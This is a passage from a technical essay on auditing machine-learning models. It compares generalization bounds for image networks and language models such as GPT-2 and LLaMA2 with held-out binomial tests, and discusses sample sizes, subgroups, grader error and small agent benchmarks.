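The paper also computes bounds for fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a particular task. For a pre-trained GPT-2, the error limit was 35.27% for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing and 38.89% for deciding whether a sentence is acceptable English. Without pre-training, the limits were 71.72% and 53.42%. These limits apply to the share of wrong answers, so they are easier to use than limits in bits. The paper compares them with a coin toss, which is wrong 50% of the time, but that baseline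 is too easy to beat if the classes are uneven. If 70% of the sentences are acceptable, a program that accepts every sentence is wrong on only 30%, which is lower than the certified limit of 38.89%.

### Why counting tokens helps

Take a model with 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, or 28 billion bits in all. As a share of the loss's range, the description-length correction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{28\times 10^9\times 0.693}{2n}}$$

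because the confidence term is too small to matter here. With a billion documents as data points, the correction is about 3.1 times the range. With a trillion tokens, it is about 0.10 of the range. If the range is 21.6 bits, these corrections are 67 bits and 2.1 bits, and guessing among 32,000 tokens costs only about 15. A developer with a billion documents could not certify this model at all, but one who may count a trillion tokens can.

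*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a valid way to count tokens as data points even though they depend on one another. For a fixed model, the proof takes the difference at each position in the text between the model's average loss over all the tokens that could have come next and its loss on the token that did. Given the preceding words, this difference is zero on average, however strongly the tokens depend on what came before. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent results. A union bound then extends this limit to every model in the code.

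Write $x_{<i}$ for the text before position $i$, $\ell_i$ for the loss at that position, $m$ for the number of tokens and $\Delta$ for the range of the loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb E\big[\ell_i \mid x_{<i}\big]\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_i+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The right-hand side looks like the earlier bounds, with tokens in place of documents, but the left-hand side is not the true error.

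### Limits for models with up to 70 billion weights

With so many data points, compression can be much milder. For GPT-2, the researchers rounded the weights of OpenAI's published models. For LLaMA2, Meta's 2023 family of models, they downloaded versions already rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight. They measured the LLaMA models' losses on Amber, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights | Data point | Limit (bits per token) | Guessing | Measured loss |
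|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, SubLoRA training | 124 million | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 | 10.53 |
| GPT-2 design, ordinary training | 124 million | Document | 70.76 | 15.62 | 4.35 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded | 124 million | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 | – |
| GPT-2 large, rounded | 774 million | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 | – |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 7 billion | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 | – |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 70 billion | Token | 6.14 | 14.97 | – |

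The token-level paper shows the LLaMA models' training losses in a chart, not a table. Its summary table lists 6.39 for the largest model, but its full results list 6.14. The 6.39 figure is apparently for the chat version.

These limits are well below guessing, and the rounded GPT-2 still writes fluent English, but guessing is an easy standard to beat. In the same paper, Lotfi and colleagues computed a limit of 10.5 bits for a simple table that predicts each token from the one before it. The limit of 10.47 for GPT-2 large is no better than that. The limit of 7.61 for GPT-2 small is clearly better, and they found that it depends on longer context, because it rose to 11.1 when they let GPT-2 see only the previous token.

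The limits also rank the models in the wrong order. Larger LLaMA models predict text better but have worse limits, so a buyer who chose between them by their certificates would pick the weaker model. The limit on the share of tokens for which the model's first guess is wrong is 47.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 56.2% for the 70-billion one. At 2 bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the formula adds about 6 percentage points to the smaller model's measured error and about 20 to the larger model's. The larger model's measured error must therefore be around 5 points lower, but the points added for its longer description more than cancel this advantage.

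The correction in these bounds depends on the number of tokens per weight, so size alone does not make them loose. At 4 bits per weight, the correction is about 0.26 of the range with 20 tokens per weight and 0.08 with 200, whether the model has a billion weights or a trillion. The developer of a model much larger than LLaMA2 would need proportionally more text to get the same correction.

### What the token-level limit averages over

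The left-hand side of the token bound averages over the contexts in the measured text, and only the next token varies. As Lotfi and colleagues state, the bound guarantees performance on newly drawn next tokens after those contexts, but not on data with different contexts. For example, if the text contains a leaflet with the words "take two tablets", the bound covers how well the model would predict other words that might have followed "take two" in that leaflet, but not how well it would predict a patient's question that appears nowhere in the text.

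The document bound is stronger in that it covers new documents from the same source. Some of the improvement from 12.12 to 7.61 bits for GPT-2 small therefore comes from bounding a different quantity, so an auditor should not compare the two figures directly.

The researchers reply that many continuations are possible after most contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model that had only memorised the text would do badly on redrawn tokens. They checked this by generating alternative continuations with LLaMA2-7B, and these varied a great deal. They also estimated the average loss of four GPT-2 models on such continuations and found that it had a 97.9% correlation with the models' average accuracy on other language tasks.

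This is some evidence that the bounded quantity matters. However, almost anything that improves with size will show a high correlation across four models of different sizes from one family. The check also used the estimated loss rather than the certified limit, and for GPT-2 the limit gets worse as the models get larger.

In at least one use, antibody design, the contexts come from the training data. Biologists start from known sequences and ask a model which changes to make. For a model with 94 million weights that they had trained on antibody sequences, the same researchers obtained a bound of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for guessing uniformly among its 29 tokens. The bound is about 33% of the guessing level, and the model's measured loss is about 21% of that level. Even here, the bound covers only the prediction of the next amino acid, not whether the antibody works.

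All the limits in the table that beat guessing are for compressed models. Another experiment in the token-level paper suggests that rounding a model's weights can change what it can recall. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short rules and some random, and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to recall the random sequences much sooner than the regular ones. A 2-bit model may likewise have lost isolated facts that the original could recall, and a certificate for one does not apply to the other. The formula could cover the 7-billion-parameter model at its usual 16 bits per weight, but it would then add about 18 percentage points to the first-guess error instead of 6.

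### From next-token loss to answers and refusals

An auditor of a chatbot wants to know how often it gives a wrong answer or helps with a request that it should refuse. A limit on next-token loss is a poor guide to either, partly because the loss is averaged over every token equally. In a 200-token medical answer, for example, the dose might be the only token that can harm the patient. If the model gives the right dose a probability of 0.1% instead of 90%, the loss on that token rises by 9.8 bits, but the average over the answer rises by only 0.05 bits, so a limit of 4.28 bits on the average cannot rule out the error.

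The loss also measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true. A model that continues a common myth in the usual words has a low loss on web pages that repeat the myth. Many high losses are harmless, such as when a model predicts "big" where the writer put "large". A limit of 47.6% on wrong first guesses is therefore not a limit on the share of questions the model answers wrongly.

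In use, the model also continues text that it has written itself. An early mistake may create a context unlike anything in the collection. The token bound does not cover such contexts, or requests that people write to get round a refusal.

Training meant to make a model fit for users can weaken its guarantee, as the chat versions of LLaMA2 show. Developers gave these versions extra dialogue training so that they would follow instructions and decline some requests. That training raised the limit from 4.28 to 4.54 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.14 to 6.40 bits for the 70-billion-parameter one. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that it hurts next-token prediction.

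A bound can in principle use any loss with a known range, including one that is 1 when an expert marks an answer as wrong. But each data point must then be a question from the target population with an expert's mark on the answer, so the bound can no longer use the trillion tokens that made the correction small.

### Limits from regions of the input space

The bounds for language models cover compressed versions of the models. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, aim to certify image networks without modifying them. They divide the space of possible inputs into regions and count the data points in each. Their computable bound adds two terms to the training error, both of which depend only on these counts, the confidence level and some constants. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 networks trained on the 1.2 million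 photographs of ImageNet, the largest with 600 million weights. For one large network with an error of 20% on validation data, the bound is 30%.

The formula uses nothing about the network except its training error, which should worry an auditor. For 50,000 training photographs, 50 equally full regions and 95% confidence, the two added terms come to about 60 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network that memorised random labels for that many photographs has no training errors, so its limit would be about 60%, but its true error is about 90%, the same as guessing.

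Than and Phan state the theorem for a network that may depend on the data, and they mention no restriction on that dependence. Either the theorem needs a further condition, or the formula fails for networks like this one. The problem seems to come from a step in the proof that treats the network as fixed while the data vary. Until someone settles this, an auditor should accept such a guarantee only if the cases used in the formula were not used in training, because the problem does not arise in that case.

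Papers also disagree about whether these bounds are vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues computed the region-based limit on error for two smaller networks, getting 86.55% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10. Guessing is wrong 90% of the time on both, and they class the method as vacuous. *Escaping Parameter Space* describes the same method as non-vacuous. The two descriptions partly concern different data. Guessing among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet is wrong 99.9% of the time, and ImageNet has many more images. But on MNIST the network misclassifies only 0.5% of test images, so a limit of 86.55% is useless even though it is below the 90% error rate of guessing.

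### A second network and measured disagreement

The method of Bazinet and colleagues uses a second network, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available. If the network in use is wrong about a case, then either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree. Writing $f$ for the network in use and $h$ for the surrogate,

$$R(f)\le R(h)+P\big(f(x)\ne h(x)\big)$$

Checking whether two networks agree requires no labels, so new unlabelled photographs are enough to bound the second term. Any bound whose conditions the surrogate meets can be used for the first term.

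A ResNet-18 network misclassified 5.84% of CIFAR-10 test photographs. At 99% confidence, the upper limits on its error rate ranged from 17.36% to 81.72%, depending on the surrogate. A compressed surrogate gave 35.06% and one with random weights gave 28.13%. For comparison, the researchers also tried a norm-based bound, which was about $4\times10^{21}$ per cent.

The sum is loose partly because cases where the surrogate is wrong and the network in use is right count twice, once as surrogate error and once as disagreement. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, about nine points more than the network in use, so even with unlimited data the sum could not have gone below about 24%.

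The lowest limit, 17.36%, came from the simplest surrogate. The researchers trained a second network on a random part of the training data and counted its errors on the rest. This is an ordinary held-out test of the surrogate, because the rest of the data played no part in training it.

The more theoretical surrogates also relied on held-out data. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the compressed surrogate's starting network on half of the training data, adjusted it through a list of numbers that takes up about 30 bytes, and computed the bound on the other half. They report that the adjustment improved the network only marginally, if at all, so the certificate is close to a test of the starting network on the second half. Picard-Weibel and colleagues made the same observation about PAC-Bayes bounds with priors built from data.

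The method also works for language models that sort texts into classes. The researchers certified two models that decide whether an Amazon review is positive, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT, a small language model, had a test loss of 0.012 and a limit of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a limit of 0.152. Judging by its maximum, the loss seems to depend on how much probability the model fails to give the right class. If so, a model that always answers "50% positive" would have a loss of 0.08, and GPT-2's limit is higher than the loss of a model that has learned nothing. However, the researchers report that GPT-2's limit on the share of wrong answers is below 50%.

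### Nearest neighbours as a stand-in

The certificate in *Escaping Parameter Space* needs no separately designed surrogate. Before a network classifies a photograph, its last hidden layer turns the photograph into a list of numbers called a representation. If the network has learned the classes well, photographs of the same class should have similar lists. A simple classifier can then label a new photograph by finding the labelled photographs with the nearest lists and choosing the most common label among them.

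The researchers divide the training data into five parts, or folds. For each fold, they train a network on the other four and then measure three rates:

- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the fold that the network has not seen
- how often it disagrees with that network on the same fold
- how often that network disagrees with the final network, trained on all the data, on new unlabelled photographs

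For a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the rates on CIFAR-10 were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Replacing each rate with an upper limit and adding the limits gives a certificate of 12.4% for the final network. Its test error was 4.3%.

| Source and method | Network | Data | Test error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues, random part of the data | Small convolutional network | MNIST | 0.50% | 1.79% |
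| Bazinet and colleagues, random part of the data | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 5.84% | 17.36% |
| *Escaping Parameter Space*, nearest neighbours | ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| *Escaping Parameter Space*, nearest neighbours | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| *Escaping Parameter Space*, nearest neighbours | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| *Escaping Parameter Space*, nearest neighbours | Small vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |

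The paper presents the nearest-neighbour limits as among the tightest for unaltered networks, and the guarantee does cover the deployed network. But the first two rates come from labelled photographs that the fold's network never saw, so one could count that network's own errors on them. Each such error is either an error of the nearest-neighbour classifier or a disagreement with it, so the network's error rate on these photographs can't exceed the sum of the two rates. Counting the errors directly would give a tighter limit with less work.

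The extra step helps explain why networks work, but adds nothing to the certificate's validity. In one experiment, the researchers added a penalty during training that pushed apart the representations of photographs in the same class. The networks still reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training data, but their test accuracy fell towards the level of random guessing. This supports the idea that well-grouped representations help a network to generalise.

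The lowest limits in the paper are for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the researchers built on the representations of frozen networks that others had already trained. With DINOv2, a family of image networks, the error was 0.9% and the limit 1.4% on CIFAR-10, and 20.9% and 23.1% on ImageNet. Here the whole certificate is a held-out test in which 80% of the labelled photographs serve as neighbours and the other 20% as test cases. It doesn't cover the frozen network's own predictions, and it requires that the network was fixed independently of those photographs.

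### The ImageNet-V2 figures and distribution shift

ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs with the same classes as ImageNet. Networks usually do worse on it than on ImageNet, and researchers use it to study distribution shift. *Escaping Parameter Space* presents its ImageNet-V2 results as extending the certificate to such a shift. With DINOv2, the measured error was 37.5% and the limit was 43.0%.

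The researchers split ImageNet-V2 itself 80/20, so both the neighbours and the test cases came from the new population. An auditor could easily misread these figures as a guarantee carried over from a classifier built on ImageNet photographs. The certificate is valid for the new population because the sample came from it, just as a fresh sample of Spanish parts would support a claim about the machine in Spain. It does not limit the error on photographs from a population that no one has sampled.

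The gap between error and limit is also wider on ImageNet-V2, at 5.5 percentage points instead of 2.2. The smaller test set explains this better than the harder setting, which is the explanation the paper gives. Only 2,000 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 photographs are left for testing, compared with 10,000 from the ImageNet validation set. For 2,000 cases and an error of 37.5%, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 43%, even with no allowance for a shift. Having only about 8 labelled neighbours per class, instead of 40, may also explain some of the higher error.

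### What a bound can add to an audit

Suppose a factory has good evidence for version 4.1 of its scratch detector and the developer delivers version 4.2. The disagreement method lets an auditor compare the two without labelling any parts. If they classify 3 of 3,000 randomly drawn photographs differently, then with 97.5% confidence the error of version 4.2 is at most about 0.3 percentage points higher. Bazinet and colleagues did this for models with rounded weights and found that the error of 4-bit versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2 could be bounded to within about 2 percentage points of the originals' error when sorting reviews. For some other losses, including the one in their Amazon certificates, the auditor can compare the two models' probabilities, again without labels. For cross-entropy, a useful limit requires labelled cases. Whatever the loss, the photographs or reviews have to come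 from the target population.

Compression bounds can also help when a developer does not disclose its training data. The researchers who certified LLaMA2 did not know what Meta had trained it on, and needed only the published weights and a large collection of text that met the formula's conditions. An auditor with black-box access could not repeat the calculation, because it requires the size of the compressed weights. For an auditor who has the weights, a low bound on the model's error on new documents is evidence that it has learned regularities in text rather than simply stored its training examples.

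A limit on a model's loss in bits per token does not specify the parts of a claim that the developer left out. If a hospital wants an assistant that gives the right dose in at least 98% of patients' questions, someone has to decide which patients and questions to include and what counts as a right answer. The hospital can then draw a random sample of those questions, have pharmacists mark the assistant's answers, and calculate a limit on the error rate it cares about.

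## Testing on a held-out random sample

To test the scratch claim, an auditor draws parts at random from everything that machine A produces. Inspectors decide which parts have scratches, and version 4.1 classifies photographs of the same parts. The auditor then calculates the limit on the network's true error from the number of parts and the number that version 4.1 misclassified. The calculation does not use the architecture, the number of weights or the training method.

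### Why the number of weights drops out

The description-length bound charges for the $C(f)$ bits of a network because the training examples helped to select it. If the developer hands over the finished weights before the auditor draws the test cases, those cases played no part in the selection. The auditor has only one candidate network, and it takes no bits to pick out one candidate. With $C(f)=0$, the formula becomes Hoeffding's limit for a fixed network, where $n$ is now the number of test cases:

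$$R(f)\le\hat R_{\text{test}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With about 600 labelled test cases, we can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 0.05 above the test error. This margin would be the same for the million-weight network as for one with a trillion weights. By comparison, the correction computed from 50,000 training examples was 14.9 for the million-weight network. The margin shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000 cases, 25 times as many.

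Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) describes the test as a game between a Learner and a Verifier. The Learner commits to a classifier, and the Verifier then draws fresh examples and calculates an upper limit on its error rate. The Learner must know nothing about the test examples when committing, so in an audit the developer should deposit a dated copy of the weights before the examples are drawn. Langford calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in this theory. An auditor who draws the examples personally has much better grounds for assuming independence than one who receives a finished test set from the developer.

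### The exact binomial limit

Hoeffding's limit holds for any loss between 0 and 1, but it is needlessly high when errors are rare. If every verdict is simply right or wrong, the number of mistakes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that uses this distribution directly. After $k$ mistakes in $n$ cases, the upper limit is the highest error rate at which a result this good would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

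$$U=\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}\ge\delta\Big\}$$

With no mistakes, the sum is $(1-p)^n$, so $U=1-\delta^{1/n}$. A network that classifies 149 random parts without a mistake therefore meets the 2% limit at 95% confidence. The auditor needs 236 parts if the network makes one mistake and 313 if it makes two. Hoeffding's formula would require about 3,750 parts even with no mistakes.

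| Test cases | Mistakes | Test error | Hoeffding limit (95%) | Exact limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 14.7% | 9.6% |
| 600 | 300 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 53.4% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The two methods nearly agree at an error of 50%, but for the low error rates that matter in certification, the auditor should use the exact limit, which standard statistics packages can compute.

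Langford recommended the exact binomial limit instead of the usual test error plus or minus two standard deviations, which treats the binomial distribution as a bell curve. If a network makes no mistakes on the test, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. A perfect score on 20 cases would then imply that the network never errs, but the exact upper limit on its error rate is 14%.

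### Testing for accuracy above 90%

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a minimum accuracy of 90% and a network that gets 94% of its test cases right. The auditor starts by assuming that the network's true accuracy is 90% or less, which is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability that a network with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would get at least 94% of the test cases right. If the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, here 0.05, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and the network passes.

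| Test cases | Right | Lower limit on true accuracy (95%) | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 88.5% | 0.117 | Fails |
| 200 | 188 | 90.4% | 0.032 | Passes |

The observed accuracy is 94% both times, but a network with a true accuracy of 90% would get 94 or more out of 100 right in almost 12% of tests, which is too often for the smaller test to be convincing. The network passes the test whenever the exact lower limit on its accuracy is above 90%, and only then. The white paper's formulas state the hypotheses in terms of the observed accuracy. They should use the true accuracy, because the observed accuracy is already known.

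A type I error is passing a network that does not meet the requirement, and the significance level caps its probability at 5%. A type II error is failing a network that does meet it, and its probability depends on the sample size and on how far the network exceeds the requirement. With 100 cases, a network needs 96 right answers to pass, so one with a true accuracy of 94% has only a 28% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 58% with 200 cases and 87% with 400.

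A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a network is bad. Schweighofer and colleagues note that only rejecting the null hypothesis leads to a meaningful conclusion. A type I error mostly harms the customer and a type II error mostly harms the developer, so the developer has good reason to pay for a larger sample. In a test of the 2% scratch claim with 1,000 parts, version 4.1 can make at most 12 mistakes and still pass. If its true error is 1.5%, the claim is true, but the network will pass only about 27% of the time. The developer would need roughly 6,000 parts for a 90% chance of passing.

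### What to fix before the test

The 5% cap applies to a single test. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of exactly 90%, so it does not exceed the requirement, and the developer may order a fresh sample of 200 cases after every failure. The chance of passing is 3.2% on each attempt, but 15% within five attempts and 48% within twenty. Adding cases to the same sample and checking again after each one has a similar effect. If nobody sets a stopping point, the network will eventually pass.

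Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose a development process in which engineers train a network, estimate its errors and compute an error bound, then add data and start again if the bound is too high. They warn that the added data may no longer match the population in use. The bound also needs a correction for repetition, since each pass gives the engineers another chance of a lucky result. The engineers could divide $\delta$ among the passes, but they have to plan the number of passes before seeing the first result. Statisticians have similar methods for tests with planned interim checks.

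An exact limit of 1.9% is valid at its stated confidence whichever threshold someone later compares it with. The threshold still belongs in the plan, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. Choosing the error measure, the sampling strategy or the group of parts after seeing the results, however, makes the stated confidence level unreliable, because the developer can then pick whichever figure looks best by chance.

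### The cost of subgroups

A customer may want a limit for each of ten colours of paint as well as for all parts together. If the auditor computes ten 95% limits, each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and with independent samples the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of limits, so the auditor computes each of the ten at 99.5% confidence, and all ten hold together with at least 95% confidence.

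With Hoeffding's formula and a margin of 0.05, each group needs

$$n=\frac{\ln(10/0.05)}{2\times0.05^2}\approx1{,}060$$

cases, so the whole test needs about 10,600 instead of 600. The correction accounts for only part of the increase, because ten uncorrected limits would already take 6,000 cases. Schweighofer and colleagues caution that Bonferroni can be too strict when there are many tests, and that less conservative methods exist.

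The correction is unnecessary if the auditor issues a single certificate, and only when all ten groups pass. If the auditor tests each group at the ordinary 5% level, an inadequate group has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of a wrong certificate is also at most 5%. The auditor does need the correction to publish ten limits that all hold together, or to let the developer sell the network for whichever colours pass. A single certificate can be hard for the developer to get, even for a good network. If the network has a 90% chance of passing in each group and the samples are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing in all ten.

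Random sampling is also inefficient when some groups are small. To collect 1,060 parts of a colour that makes up 2% of production, the auditor would have to draw about 53,000 parts. Sampling each colour separately takes fewer parts, and the auditor can still get the overall figure by weighting each colour's result by its share of production.

The same difficulty affects an upper limit on the network's miss rate, the share of scratched parts it fails to detect. If one part in a hundred is scratched, a random sample of 1,000 parts contains about ten scratched ones. Even if the network finds all ten, the exact upper limit on its miss rate is 26%. An auditor who wants to show that the miss rate is at most 2% needs at least 149 scratched parts, which means inspecting around 15,000 random parts.

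### Held-out tests and bounds from training data

A held-out test uses labelled cases that could have improved the network. Langford points out that for some learning methods and problems, adding the test cases to the training data would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. Developers of networks for rare diseases may have only a few dozen labelled patients, so they have some reason to prefer a bound that lets them train on all their data.

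Langford compared the two approaches on standard datasets. For decision trees, on the smaller datasets, a bound computed from all the data was sometimes lower than the limit from a 20% test set. But for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, a PAC-Bayes bound was higher than the limit from a test set, even on a dataset with about 145 examples.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tested PAC-Bayes under more favourable conditions, using artificial problems with one-dimensional inputs and datasets of as few as 30 examples. They trained separate learning methods on 80,000 of these problems to make each kind of limit as low as possible. For PAC-Bayes, they also optimised the prior and the form of the limit. They then compared the average limits, at 90% confidence, on 1,024 new problems.

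The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than test limits computed with the Chernoff formula, an approximation tighter than Hoeffding's. The exact binomial limit, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing, was lower still. Foong and colleagues explain part of the difference mathematically. When training leaves the posterior equal to the prior, the PAC-Bayes bounds they studied can at best match the Chernoff limit, which is higher than the exact one. With one mistake in 18 test cases, for example, the Chernoff limit is about 24% and the exact limit is about 20%.

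However, the tested classifier was less accurate, despite its lower error bound. With 40% of the data used for training or for the prior, its true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which could learn from all the examples. A developer with 30 examples may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and a stronger guarantee.

#### Self-certified networks

A "self-certified" network learns from all the available data and gets its certificate from part of the same data. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata, Shawe-Taylor and Szepesvári trained such networks on two image datasets. They built the prior from 50% or 70% of the training images and computed the certificate on the rest. The certificates hold with 96.5% confidence and apply to the randomised network.

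| Data | Images used for the certificate | Prior network's test error | Final network's test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30,000 | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, lowest certificate | 15,000 | 14.90% | 14.75% | 16.67% |
| CIFAR-10, a different training objective | 15,000 | 14.90% | 14.63% | 18.06% |

These certificates are far more informative than the limits of 16% to 22% that Dziugaite and Roy obtained for an easier version of MNIST. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives tighter formulas for such certificates and claims the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. However, the certificates in the table are five years older and were already well below the 90% error of guessing.

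Picard-Weibel and colleagues observed that such bounds come close to a plain test of the prior network, and the same is true here. If that network had the same error rate on the certificate images as on the test images, the exact limits would have been about 1.2% for MNIST and 15.4% for CIFAR-10, both lower than the certificates. On CIFAR-10, the extra training reduced the error by less than 0.3 percentage points but raised the guaranteed limit by more than one percentage point.

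Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found a clearer advantage for PAC-Bayes certificates on very small datasets. They randomly removed up to 98% of the data from four public datasets, leaving 92 and 75 examples in the two smallest. At those sizes, the limits from held-out tests were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% and 50%.

This seems to contradict Foong and colleagues. The paper suggests that the results differ because of the data and training methods, but the size of the test sets probably matters more. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues held out only 10% of the data, or about nine of 92 cases, and even a perfect score on so few gives a limit of 31% on the error rate at their confidence level. The best tests of Foong and colleagues used 60% of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results when they held out 20%, but they did not try holding out as much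 as 60%. Their experiment shows that a bound can beat a very small test, but a developer with 92 examples could hold out more of them.

Self-certification also takes more computation, both to train the network and to compute the certificate. The randomised network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, and computing the certificates in both papers involved drawing 150,000 random sets of weights.

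A bound is useful when fresh labelled cases are extremely scarce and the developer needs all of them for training. It can also help when no untouched cases remain, if the developer can show that the code or prior did not depend on the data used to compute the bound. But if the developer can obtain a few hundred new labelled cases from the target population, testing on them is cheaper and easier to check, and usually gives a tighter upper limit on the error rate of the network that customers will use.

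### Counting cases for language models and agents

The formulas also apply to a language model if the auditor can draw questions at random and mark each answer right or wrong. The difficulty is in deciding how many independent cases there are. Suppose that the hospital tests its assistant on 1,000 questions about 100 patients, with ten questions for each patient. If the assistant misreads a patient's kidney results, it may get all ten questions wrong. For groups of $m$ questions whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision is

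$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 180 independent ones. A safe approach is to treat each patient as one case, with the share of that patient's questions answered wrongly as the loss. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies with $n=100$ and gives a margin of 12 percentage points. The hospital would learn more from 1,000 patients with one question each.

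#### Repeated answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of a wrong answer to question $x$. If the auditor asks $n$ random questions $k$ times each, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}[q(x)]+\frac{\mathbb E[q(x)(1-q(x))]}{k}\right)$$

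Asking each question repeatedly reduces only the second term, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. If a model always fails on a fifth of the questions and always succeeds on the rest, ten answers to each of 100 questions give no more information than one answer to each. If it instead has a 20% chance of failing each time it answers any question, those 1,000 answers give as much information as single answers to 1,000 questions. Auditors can't know beforehand which case is closer, so they should add more questions before adding more repetitions.

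The claim must also specify how many attempts the model gets. A model that gives a forbidden answer in 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of giving it at least once in ten attempts. The 5% matters to a user who asks once, and the 40% to someone worried about users who keep trying. Developers can also make a weak agent look strong by counting a task as solved if any of ten runs succeeded.

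#### Prompt wording

A test with one fixed wording supports a claim only about that wording. If users phrase their questions in many ways, the target population includes those phrasings, so the auditor should sample them along with the questions. A developer who tries 20 instructions on the test questions and reports the best result is choosing among 20 systems. If each has a true error of 20% and their results are independent, the best will on average show an error of about 15% on 200 questions. The Bonferroni correction replaces $\ln(1/0.05)$ with $\ln(20/0.05)$, which is twice as large, so the developer needs twice as many questions for the same margin. Alternatively, the developer can choose one instruction using other questions and test only that instruction.

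#### Human and model graders

Inspectors can usually agree on whether a part has a scratch, but the quality of a written answer may be a matter of judgment. Testers often use a second language model as the grader because experts are slow and expensive. If the grader flags a share $s$ of the wrong answers and a share $r$ of the right ones, it reports an error rate of

$$sR+r(1-R)$$

where $R$ is the true error. With $s=0.5$ and $r=0$, a model that gets 4% of its answers wrong appears to have an error of 2%. A larger test only makes the wrong figure more precise.

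To correct for this, the auditor can put an upper limit on the true error. Every wrong answer is either one the grader flagged or one it missed, so the true error is at most the share of answers flagged plus the share of unflagged answers that are wrong. Experts can estimate the second share by marking a random sample of unflagged answers. If 300 of these are all right, at most 1.2% of unflagged answers are wrong, with 97.5% confidence. Adding this to a 97.5% upper limit on the share of answers flagged gives a 95% upper limit on the true error. The experts must not see the grader's verdicts, and the test plan needs a rule for when they disagree with each other.

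#### Small benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions or tasks that many developers use. Agents are models that carry out many steps with tools. Their tasks can take hours to run and check, so agent benchmarks are often small. An agent that completes 45 of 50 independent tasks has an observed success rate of 90%, but the exact lower confidence limit is about 80%. If it completes all 50, the limit is 94%.

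The bell-curve method that Langford criticised in 2005 is still common in this field. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against it in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. They find that error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT), the mathematical justification for the bell curve, are too narrow on small benchmarks, and they recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones. For a plain count of successes on independent tasks, the exact limit is a cautious choice.

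When two agents attempt the same tasks, the auditor should compare them task by task. Suppose the first completes 45 of 50 and the second 40. If the first completed every task the second did and five more, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the first would be 3% if the agents were equally good. If the first alone completed seven tasks and the second alone completed two, that probability would be 9%, although the totals are the same. The runs also have to be independent, so testers should reset the computer between tasks to prevent files left by one run from affecting the next.

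### Whether a benchmark is a random sample

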